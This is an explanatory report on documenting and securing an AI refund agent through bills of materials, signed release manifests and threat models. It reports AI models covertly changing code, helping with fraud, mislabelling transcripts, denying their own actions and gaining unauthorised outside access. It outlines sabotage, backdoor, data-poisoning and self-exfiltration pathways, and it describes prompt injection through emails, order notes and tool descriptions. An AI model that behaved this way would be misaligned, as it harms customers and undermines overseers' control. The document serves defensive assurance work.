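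Suppose the refund agent had been running at the time. The announcement named the component and the affected versions, so with a complete SBOM for each of its systems, the shop could have found every server with an affected version of XZ Utils in minutes. It would then have replaced the component and generated a new SBOM. Without an inventory, staff would have had to inspect the servers one at a time.

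A program may contain a flawed component without ever running the flawed part, so a match doesn't always mean danger. Software producers can publish machine-readable advisories, in formats such as Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), that state whether a flaw affects their product. This can save customers needless work.

The search would cover only the shop's own systems. The model provider's servers might contain the same component, and the shop would have to ask the provider or wait for an advisory to find out. This is a serious gap, since customers' emails and addresses pass through those servers.

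A bill of materials allows similar searches for models and datasets. If researchers found that someone had tampered with a popular training dataset, a company with good records could look up which of its models had used the data and which later models were derived from them. For the refund agent, the search would return "unknown". That is better than an empty field, which a search would skip, because the shop would know to ask its provider.

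The G7 group states that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure, and that companies must connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency, also states that the benefit depends on having the right tools. The shop therefore needs a scanner that compares the 212 libraries with new advisories every day, and a named person to receive the results.

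### What an agent is allowed to do

A higher refund limit, such as the rise to 1,000 euros considered earlier, gives the agent more authority without adding or replacing any component, so an inventory of components may show no change.

The G7 group considered including an element for an AI system's level of autonomy or decision-making, which it thought could help in judging how much damage a compromised system might do. It accepted that autonomy was relevant to cybersecurity but left the element out because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements. A company could still describe its agent's limits under security controls, but the group does not ask for this.

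*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 AI agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. An MCP server offers the agent a set of tools and describes each one in ordinary language.

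Tool descriptions set a third-party server apart from other software packages. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that tool names, descriptions and parameters directly affect what the agent plans and which tools it calls. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious server can steal data through instructions hidden in a tool's description. If the server runs on the supplier's machines, the description could change without any change to the customer's own software. A useful bill would therefore include a hash of each description.

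*MCP Pitfall Lab* and Chu both propose bills of materials for agents. *AgentRiskBOM* (June 2026) comes with a more extensive evaluation. It is designed to sit on top of existing bills, which it links to instead of copying. Its fields fall into ten groups, and several of them would close gaps in the refund agent's entry:

- **Tools.** The refund tool moves money, has a limit of 200 euros and can't undo a payment.
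- **Credentials.** The agent's key for the payment service can issue refunds but can't make other transfers.
- **Memory.** The agent keeps nothing between emails, apart from what the order system stores.
- **Approvals.** Refunds up to the limit need none, and a named member of staff can stop all of them.
- **Logs.** The shop logs everything the agent does.

The researchers filled in the AgentRiskBOM format for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and all 13 records passed an automatic check. They then scored four types of bill of materials on 16 capabilities. AgentRiskBOM covered 14, while an SBOM, an AI bill of materials and a machine-learning bill of materials covered one or two each. This is weak evidence that AgentRiskBOM is better, because most of the 16 capabilities, such as approval gates and credential scope, correspond to fields the researchers designed into it.

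A second comparison has the same weakness. The researchers wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and counted a category as visible if a bill had the fields a reviewer would need to notice it. AgentRiskBOM made all the relevant categories visible, compared with an average of 20.9% for an AI bill of materials and 10.5% for an SBOM. No one attacked the agents, so the percentages don't show whether reviewers with the extra fields would prevent any harm.

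In another test, the researchers made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off a log. Their software found all 33 and classified them correctly. A perfect score is unsurprising when a program compares two structured files, and the program would miss a change that nobody had declared. But the comparison is easy to run before every release, and it would flag the higher refund limit if that had its own field.

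Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Most also lacked the records an investigator would need after an incident. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 for logging and related evidence, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. A company that deploys one of these agents can add its own logs, and probably should, given these scores. The risk levels are less reliable. A second scoring method ranked the agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but assigned the same level, such as "moderate" or "high", in only 46% of cases.

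A list of tools doesn't show which agent can use which tool. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing generators of AI and agent bills of materials on 100 programs. One produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no agents or tools. Another found 971 components, including agents, tools and prompts, but didn't link any agent to its tools. The third found 141 components and 22 links, nearly all between an agent and its model. The paper's own tool, which traces connections through the source code, found 2,295 components and 1,008 links.

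The additional links AgentFlow finds are not necessarily correct, and it reads only Python programs built with five common frameworks. But links of this kind do reveal risks. Across 5,399 programs, AgentFlow reported 238 in which untrusted text might reach a powerful tool. Two of the researchers checked 100 such reports by hand and confirmed 73. In the refund agent's bill, the mail connector and the refund tool look harmless when listed separately, but the link between them creates a risk because anyone can write to the connector and the refund tool pays out money.

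### How complete are real bills?

Generating an AI bill of materials is now easy, but filling it with useful information is not. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an open-source OWASP generator on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They chose models with more than 100 downloads. The generator also scores each bill for completeness:

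score = P × Σ wᵢ × (fields present in category i ÷ all fields in category i)

The weights wᵢ are 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic facts about the model, 30 for model-card information, and 10 for links to outside sources. P lowers the total if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.3 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7.

Even these scores overstate how complete the bills are. Every bill had all the required fields, which mostly identify the format and the document, so every bill started with 20 points before any penalty. Model-card information was only 19.5% complete on average. About 73% of the bills gave a licence and 39% named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 had a meaningful one. None had the autonomy field, which the generator also checks for.

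Publishers who document their models badly are one cause, but the generator is probably another. Almost every bill had a metadata score of 40%, although the models came from thousands of publishers, which suggests that the generator fills in the same few fields each time. Erfan and colleagues also made the bills themselves, so their figures show how much a bill generated from public information could contain, not how many publishers issue one.

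Language models can fill some of the gaps by reading code and documentation. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that copies structured facts, such as training settings and test scores, directly from development software and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields. Pepe and colleagues tested their tool on eight projects and rated 91% of the 124 fields it produced perfect or good. The copied facts were consistently right, but the language model sometimes invented details. It was also weak at describing the limitations of the AI models being documented, which the project files often didn't mention.

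AIGen used a small model that runs on a company's own computers. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't report a weakness that nobody had written down. An invented limitation does more harm than an empty field because a buyer may rely on it, so someone who knows the system should check every generated description. AIGen handles unclear licences more safely, by entering SPDX's standard value "NoAssertion". But if required fields are missing, it only logs the problem and continues, so a release gate would need a separate check that stops the release.

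Suppliers have few reasons to do this work, because they bear the cost while customers get most of the benefit, and full disclosure could reveal trade secrets. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM for products with digital elements, but the AI Act doesn't specifically require an AI bill of materials. Friedman and Leiserson say adoption is still at an early stage. Several companies sell AI bills as a service, at least two open-source projects make tools for them, and more than one major contractor claims to use them internally, but these examples don't show how common AI bills are.

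Friedman and Leiserson recommend that a working group define the minimum contents while governments and large buyers start with a lighter demand than a complete bill. Suppliers would have to keep an internal record of their components, respond when new risks emerge and answer customers' specific questions. If the working group finishes its definition before anyone demands the bills, it may take years and produce something that nobody asks for. Suppliers will face a different list from each customer, and may oppose the whole idea, if buyers demand complete bills before the contents are agreed.

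Similar requirements already exist. The payment-card industry's security standard requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it. In the United States, a 2023 law requires government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. Customers still have to trust the supplier's word, and Friedman and Leiserson suggest contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification as partial remedies.

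The shop is too small a customer to make the provider publish its training data, but before signing a contract it could ask which version of the model it will use, how much notice it will get before that version changes, how long the provider keeps customers' emails, and whether the provider will report flaws in the software on its own servers. The answers would fill in the model version and data usage in the shop's bill of materials, and give the shop a contact to call when the next flaw appears.

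## How can the evidence be tied to the system that shipped?

Suppose the shop's testers attack the refund agent on Monday, a developer edits the system prompt on Wednesday, and the agent goes live on Friday. The red-team report describes a configuration that no customer will use, though it may be accurate about that configuration. The HarnessRisk experiment showed that attack success can depend heavily on the software around a model, so the shop can't assume that Monday's results still hold.

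Large developers have the same problem. TAIRC cites OpenAI's GPT-5 system card from August 2025 as an example. The product combined a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose between them, but the evaluations focused on particular models, so a reader needs to know which model produced each result.

TAIRC recommends that every document include a date, an owner, a revision history and the exact version of the system it describes. This helps, but someone has to keep the version number up to date. If a developer changed the system but forgot to change "version 27" to "version 28", all the documents would still appear to match. Cryptography can identify the files themselves, without relying on the version number.

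### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code called a hash. The word "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. To check a file, the shop computes its hash again and compares it with the recorded one. A match shows that the file is identical to the original, but not who made it. Someone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make them match.

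A digital signature makes this kind of substitution detectable. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. Signing software hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the private key for exactly this file. The check can pass even if the signer stole the private key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an AI security industry coalition, cites the SolarWinds incident as an example of this danger.

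Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a temporary key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that a verifier then checks the signature, the identity in the certificate and an entry in a public log. Someone who takes over the account can still sign as its owner, but the owner could notice the log entry.

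An attestation is a signed statement about an identified file or system. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, which give a file's hash, from provenance claims, which describe the process and inputs that produced it, and property claims, which cover anything else, such as a test score. The shop's test lead might sign the statement "Configuration 7c1e… was tested with 500 injection attacks on 24 November, and the refund tool paid out in six of them" (illustrative figures). A reader first decides whether to trust the test lead and then checks the signature.

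If a developer signs a model only when publishing it, an insider could tamper with it between training and signing. CoSAI therefore advises developers to sign as early as possible and users to check the signature as late as possible, ideally just before they load the model.

### A release manifest for the refund agent

A release manifest is a signed list of everything in a release and the evidence for it. CoSAI recommends a single signed list of hashes for all of a model's files, because separate signatures complicate checking and can become inconsistent. The list for a system has to cover more than the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and configuration files around a model. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs stops this attack, but signing the weights alone doesn't, because developers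 often change the other files after signing.

Suppose version 1.5.0 of the refund agent also searches an index of the shop's help pages. Its parts could look like this (all values are illustrative, and the hashes are shortened).

| Part | Version | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | example-3-2026-09-14 | None, because the shop has no file |
| System prompt | 28 | 41d0… |
| Refund policy | 9 | b77e… |
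| Refund tool | 2.1, limit of 200 euros | 0c95… |
| Mail connector and order lookup | 1.8 | e21a… |
| Help-page index | Built on 20 November | 5f38… |
| Input filter | 5 | a6c4… |
| Server software, with 212 libraries | 1.5.0 | 93bd… |

The test reports have to name the configuration, and the manifest has to list the test reports, so the shop needs to proceed in order:

1. The shop puts the list of parts into a fixed format and hashes it. The result, 7c1e…, identifies the configuration.
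2. The test system computes the same identifier from the files it has loaded and writes it into every test report.
3. The shop adds the hashes of the test reports, the bill of materials, the threat model, the cards and the rollback plan.
4. The heads of operations and security sign the complete manifest.
5. The live server hashes its own files when it starts, and refuses to run if the signature is missing or any hash differs.

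With this in place, Wednesday's edit would have changed the hash of the prompt, and the server would not have started on Friday. The refund limit also has to be in one of the hashed files, because if it were a setting on the payment company's website, someone could raise it without changing the identifier.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes similar checks for KServe, a widely used platform for running models. Under this design, a missing signature must block startup, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The server also needs a record of which version to expect, because the attacker could substitute an older release that has a known flaw but was signed by the same company. Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing it in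 a separate pass afterwards added 53%.

The help-page index is harder to handle because every page edit changes its hash and so creates a new configuration. The shop could rebuild the index weekly and run a short test each time. Customers' emails and orders can't be in the manifest because they arrive after the release.

Software can also use attestations to decide whether a release goes ahead. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which an AI agent must collect signed statements about the tests, code review and security scan from three separate services before it can deploy software. A fixed rule allows the deployment only if the tests pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two people have approved it with no unresolved comments, and the scan finds no critical or high-severity flaws. Each statement contains an identifier for that one deployment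 and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse old results.

### Recording where a model came from

When a company documents its own training, others have to trust it to report honestly. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that acts as a neutral third party and writes the record itself. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and records the software environment. It then signs an attestation and an AI bill of materials, which anyone with the platform's public key can check.

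The threat model assumes that the developer may be dishonest and that the platform is not. It covers four main kinds of attack:

| Attack | Defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful input, such as a model file with hidden code | Safe loading, checks on data format, isolated containers | Poisoned or biased data in a valid format |
| Interference with training | No custom code; read-only containers with few privileges | An escape from the container |
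| Changes to the finished model or records | Hashes and signatures | Theft of the platform's signing key |
| Unauthorised access | Login through an outside service | No alerts for suspicious activity |

Unknown flaws and back doors in the platform are out of scope. A customer therefore has to trust one operator instead of many developers. This is an improvement only if the operator has less reason to lie than the developers do.

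Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That is about 3% of the shortest training time and less than 0.2% of the longest. These were small jobs on a single computer, and larger files take longer to hash. Kliukovkin's separate pass over 140 GB took about 20 minutes, but that would still be short compared with the time needed to train a model of that size.

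The bigger drawback is that developers can't run their own code on AIBoMGen, because such code could falsify the record. The platform currently supports only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression, so it couldn't train the refund agent's language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and suggest that secure hardware could later allow custom code.

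*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) uses linked records instead of a central observer. Each dataset, piece of code, set of weights and deployed system has its own signed and versioned record, which links to the records of whatever it came from. A customer can follow the links from the deployed system back to the training data. If a flaw turns up in a training library, the developer can follow them in the other direction to find the affected models.

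This suits an industry where one company collects the data, another trains the model and a third deploys it. But the customer has to trust every signer in the chain. If the company that trained the model names the wrong dataset, its signature will still be valid, whereas AIBoMGen would have recorded the dataset used in training.

Safronov and colleagues list detecting poisoned data among TAIBOM's uses. Hashes can reveal changes made to a dataset after its owner signed it, but not poisoning that happened earlier. TAIBOM also has no procedure yet for withdrawing trust, so if a dataset turns out to be poisoned, every record that depends on it keeps its valid signature until someone finds and replaces that record.

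### Signed models in public repositories

Tools for signing models are ready for use. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The library works with Sigstore and conventional keys. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, another model-sharing site, that signs each model automatically under the uploader's account.

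Fewer systems check the signatures. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to install the library and run a command that names IBM's signing identity, a simple step that is easy to forget. Kliukovkin found that checks were still manual when a platform downloads a model to run it, although Red Hat distributes a tool that can add them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face supported signed changes but had no stated policy on signing. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a security model on the site based on scanning for malware, unsafe file formats and exposed secrets. Unlike a signature, scanning can catch a malicious file from a genuine publisher, but it doesn't show who published the file.

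A careful user may still check the signature on a different file from the one they run. Many people run a quantized model, a compressed copy with less precise numbers, which often comes from someone other than the original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such models on Hugging Face. None recorded the software environment that produced the compressed file, so an outsider couldn't reliably repeat the process and compare hashes.

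Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they matched one file exactly. When they added a compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model, they matched seven on one common type of processor. Publishers could therefore close much of the gap by recording these details. Until they do, the original developer's signature doesn't protect against a malicious change during compression, and the person who made the change can validly sign the result.

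### Hosted models

The refund agent's model runs on the provider's servers, so the shop has no file to hash and has to rely on the model's name, which may not identify a fixed version. Anthropic states that "claude-sonnet-4-6" refers to one version, whose weights and configuration it doesn't update. The similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated version of that model. Anthropic's *Models overview* advises customers to use dated versions in production, because aliases typically switch to a new version within a week of its release.

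OpenAI also uses aliases. According to its *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and its service for developers, without renaming the model. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers asked for a dated version of a GPT-5 chat model because they couldn't stop it from changing.

Dated versions don't last either. In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove several image models, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The shop should therefore put the model's withdrawal date in its manifest.

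A fixed model name still relies on the provider's promise, and the shop could ask for a more precise one. In a signed attestation, the provider would state that between two dates all requests for example-3-2026-09-14 went to weights with a certain hash, behind certain filters. This wouldn't reveal the weights. The shop couldn't check the hash against a file, but it would notice if the hash changed from one month to the next, and an auditor with access to the weights could verify it. If the attestation had an expiry date, the provider would have to renew it.

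Secure hardware could replace some of this trust by signing a record of which program ran on which inputs. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such hardware adds cost, ties users to particular suppliers and has a history of security flaws. A small shop is unlikely to get either kind of attestation on request, so its main protection is to keep testing the model's behaviour.

Suppose the shop replays the same 200 test emails every night, and the agent normally gets about eight of them wrong. Because that number varies from night to night, the shop sets an alarm at 15 errors. If the errors are independent, chance alone would trigger the alarm on one or two nights in a hundred. An update that doubled the error rate would trigger it on almost two nights in three, so the shop would probably notice within a couple of days. A lower threshold would catch more changes but cause more false alarms.

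After an alarm, the shop can halt refunds and repeat the red-team tests. A night without an alarm is less conclusive, because an update may affect only a kind of email that isn't among the 200.

### Signed statements can be false

Salfeld-Nebgen's design can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true, a limit he accepts. If the test lead signed a report on 500 attacks that nobody carried out, the signature would still be valid, the configuration identifier would be correct and the server would start normally. The provider's attestation about its weights has the same limit.

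CoSAI relies on accountability here. The signature ties a false claim to its author, and readers who discover the falsehood can stop trusting that author. This deters a large provider with many customers more than an unknown uploader who can open a new account. The deterrent also depends on someone discovering the falsehood, which may happen only after the agent has paid out money.

The shop can make its reports harder to falsify by getting statements from parties with different interests. The payment company, for example, could sign its own log of the payments made during the test, so the test lead would need the company's help to hide a successful attack. A sceptical buyer could also ask to repeat 50 of the 500 attacks. The manifest lists the exact prompt, tools, index and filters to load, but the buyer will still depend on the provider to supply the same model.

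## What should the threat model contain?

Five hundred attacks on the refund agent are weak evidence if they all use the same trick. The shop needs a threat model before it can choose better tests. Much of the red-team report, the system card and the rollback plan also builds on the threat model.

### The parts of a threat model

Threat models vary in layout, but a useful one has the eight parts below. The entries for the refund agent are illustrative.

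| Part | What it covers | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the developer wants to protect | Money; customers' names, addresses and orders |
| Actors | Anyone or anything that could cause harm, on purpose or not | Customers, strangers, staff, suppliers, the agent itself |
| Entry points | Places where outside input gets in | The inbox |
| Data flows | Routes that information takes | Emails and order records to the model provider; refund requests to the payment company |
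| Trust boundaries | Points where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust | Between the inbox and the server; between the server and each supplier |
| Assumptions | Conditions the developer relies on but doesn't enforce | The payment company sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order |
| Controls | Measures that prevent, limit or detect harm | Input filter, 200-euro limit, payment log |
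| Residual risks | Harm that could still happen, and who accepts it | An occasional wrong refund; head of operations |

Assumptions are the easiest part to leave out, because people rarely write down what seems obvious. They are also easy to mistake for controls. The 200-euro limit is a control because the shop's own refund tool enforces it. The rule that refunds go to the original card is an assumption until someone at the shop tries to send a refund elsewhere and confirms that the attempt fails.

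### Where email meets private data and money

A stranger's email crosses one trust boundary when it reaches the shop's server and another when the server sends it to the model provider. Once the server adds the order record, one block of text contains the stranger's words, the shop's instructions and a customer's private data, and the model's answer can start a payment.

This is the most dangerous point in the system, and the shop can't put a reliable boundary there. Syed and colleagues explain that current language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. The shop should therefore assume that once the model has read an email, its output may be whatever the sender wanted.

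That assumption means the important controls belong in ordinary software that never interprets the email, rather than in the model. The server can refuse to look up orders that don't belong to the sender's address, whatever order number the model supplies. If refunds really go only to the original card, a stranger gains nothing by triggering one, so the most likely thief is a customer with a genuine order.

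### Methods and catalogues

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is an acronym for six kinds of threat. An analyst goes through the data flows and asks at each point whether any of the six could occur:

- **Spoofing:** a stranger forges a customer's email address.
- **Tampering:** someone edits the refund policy without permission.
- **Repudiation:** someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise. The agent's own messages wouldn't settle such a dispute, since agents in Huyut's bank experiment sometimes denied what they had just done.
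- **Information disclosure:** a reply contains another customer's address.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of emails delays real customers and runs up the bill for the model.
- **Elevation of privilege:** the author of an email gains the agent's power to pay refunds, usually through prompt injection.

STRIDE suits any software, so it offers no detail about attacks on AI. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers those attacks. Version 2026.07, from MITRE (2026), groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, or goals, such as reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration. Each technique has labels for the kinds of system it affects and for its maturity. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a more realistic test, and "realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. The labels help a small team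 decide what to read first, but they don't show how likely anyone is to try a technique on a shop.

The catalogue also changes quickly. MITRE's September 2025 edition had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, and in October MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, lateral movement, in which an attacker spreads from one system to others. In the tactic's description, MITRE warns that AI agents can be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. A year later, according to its *Updates* (2026), MITRE also added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, its general catalogue, so a team that reads only ATLAS may miss some.

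OWASP's lists are much shorter, with ten entries each. Its 2025 list for language-model applications begins with prompt injection and includes leaks of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", or more permissions or autonomy than a system needs. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, begins with goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privileges, and also includes memory poisoning. Memory poisoning barely applies to the refund agent, which keeps nothing between emails, but the shop should record that reason because a later version might have a memory.

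Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that, in its consulting work, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. The catalogues supply a vocabulary, but they mostly describe attackers, and some of the agent failures that Syed and colleagues list involve no attacker. In one of their examples, an agent told to remove "old" files deletes active ones with "old" in their names. In another, a loop makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. To find accidents like these, the shop can ask, as safety engineers do, what would happen if each step failed, ran twice or finished late.

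### Five threats, from control to accepted risk

A list of threats is more useful if each threat leads to a test and a decision. The table below does this for configuration 7c1e… of the refund agent. All entries are illustrative.

| Threat | Control | Test | Result | Residual risk and who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's email hides an order to pay an unjustified refund | Input filter; 200-euro limit; refunds only to the original card | 500 injection attacks | Six payouts | Up to 200 euros per payout; head of operations |
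| A stranger forges a customer's address and asks where a parcel is going | Server rejects mail that fails sender checks | 100 forged emails | No private data sent | Customers whose real mailbox is hijacked; head of security |
| A customer falsely says a parcel never arrived | Agent checks the delivery status | | | Some fraud, as with human staff; head of operations |
| The payment company answers late, and the server sends the same refund again | Payment company rejects a repeated reference number | 50 simulated delays | No double payments | Duplicate requests with a new reference number; head of operations |
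| The model provider leaks stored emails and order records | Contract requires deletion after 30 days | The shop can't test this | None | |

The double refund is the accident with no attacker, and the leak is the supplier failure. A completed row can still reveal a problem. Six payouts in 500 attacks is a rate of 1.2%, so if attempts are independent, someone who sends 100 such emails has a 70% chance of at least one payout (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰). The head of operations accepted a loss "per payout" without any limit on the number of attempts, so the shop should probably add one.

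The row on false claims lists a control and a signature but no test, so the head of operations has accepted a risk that nobody has measured. "As with human staff" is a guess, because a member of staff might notice that the same customer has reported three lost parcels since March, while the agent sees each email on its own. Testing the agent on a few dozen made-up complaints, some representing honest claims and some false ones, would show how often it pays false claims.

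The row on the provider's leak explains why there is no test, but nobody has accepted the residual risk. Perhaps the head of security thinks it belongs to the provider, and the head of operations thinks it belongs to security. But customers gave their addresses to the shop. A release gate that rejects empty cells would force one of them to decide whether to accept the risk, or lead the shop to send the provider less data.

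Reading the table from right to left also shows whether the shop pays for a control or runs a test that matches no threat. If it does, either the work is unnecessary or someone had a threat in mind and never wrote it down.

### When the model itself is the source of harm

In most of the shop's rows, the model is a weak point for someone else to exploit. A company that trains frontier models also has to consider what a model might do on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a threat model of this kind under the title "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In Anthropic's scenario, such a model has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions, which makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic describes eight pathways, which form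 four pairs:

- The model undermines safety research, either by quietly holding back effort on many tasks or by sabotaging particular ones.
- It helps future misaligned models by hiding back doors in code or poisoning training data.
- It evades control by copying itself to outside computers or by running unnoticed inside the company.
- It undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

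None of these is itself a catastrophe. METR (2026), a research organisation that reviewed an earlier report on the same risk, quotes Anthropic describing its pathways as "intermediate unwanted outcomes" that create the conditions for one. The pathways are useful for planning because a company may be able to detect a back door in time to prevent the disaster it would have allowed.

When the attacker is the AI model itself, it needs no entry point because it already writes code and runs experiments for the company. The important trust boundaries lie between the model and whatever it can change, including the training of its successors. Controls also can't depend on the model's own account of its work.

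The scope is narrow, however. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) excluded honest mistakes and intentional misuse from its threat model, so it would not have covered the double refund or the hidden order to pay. A frontier developer needs other threat models for mistakes and misuse. The August report has separate sections on automated AI research and on chemical and biological weapons.

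Anthropic then has to argue that eight pathways are enough. It divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts:

total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other routes + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

Most of the analysis concerns the first term. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is that the second term is low, and Claim 8 is that the third is low. If Claim 7 is wrong, the analysis of the eight pathways may still be sound, but the total could be much higher than Anthropic thinks.

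The case for Claim 7 is essentially that Anthropic's staff thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these pathways. This has some weight, because they know their own systems and would probably notice an obvious gap. But the same people wrote the list and judged it complete, and a capable model might find a pathway they missed.

The list of pathways has also changed between editions. The pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) had nine, including one about leaks that later editions dropped. The next edition had eight, the April update had six, and the August report has eight again. Some of these changes may reflect scope or grouping rather than new ideas about what could go wrong, but the number still seems to depend a good deal on who draws up the list and when.

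Outside review has so far provided only a limited check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only the report can test its reasoning and suggest missing pathways, but they can't search the company's systems for such pathways.

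The shop doesn't need a Claim 7 for payments. If it caps total refunds at 2,000 euros a day, for instance, even a threat that nobody thought of can't cost it more than that. Anthropic has no comparable cap on the harm from a missed pathway, so it matters far more that its list is complete.

A small developer still shouldn't assume that its model will always act in the developer's interest. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models, acting as agents, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. The simulations don't show how often such things happen in real use. The fraud case is a good reason to test how the refund agent responds when a customer openly asks for help with a false claim.

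### How threat models fail

**False assumptions.** Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases. Anyone reading the threat model for such a test would have read that it was isolated from the internet and accepted it. Trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment would have exposed the error in seconds.

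Finding the consequences took much longer. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. That search had missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August.

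A control can also be in place but miss some entry points. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons were not running on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The shop could make a similar mistake if staff forwarded some customers' emails to the agent through an internal form that bypassed the input filter. The shop should therefore test each control on every entry point.

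**Borrowed templates.** The shop could fill a respectable threat model with entries from OWASP and ATLAS in an afternoon, but it would probably omit the customer who lies about a parcel, because that is ordinary fraud, not an attack on AI. A specific analysis can take much more work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that Anthropic's pilot took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, and that studying real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. The shop needs days rather than months, but it should start from its own data flows and then check the catalogues for gaps.

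**Missed threats.** The refund agent's threat model lists the inbox as the only entry point, but customers can also type delivery notes when they place an order, and those notes are part of the order record. An instruction hidden in a note would reach the model weeks later, alongside a harmless email about a parcel. The input filter would miss it because it checks only emails.

Delayed attacks like this one are also poorly covered in research. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security into a grid of seven system layers and four timescales, from attacks that work within one model call to those that lie dormant in training data. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that develop across sessions or lie dormant. Seven of the 28 cells had no published defence, although researchers had documented attacks in three of them. Chu sorted the papers alone and left out most conference talks and suppliers'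 security notices, so companies may have defences that the grid doesn't show.

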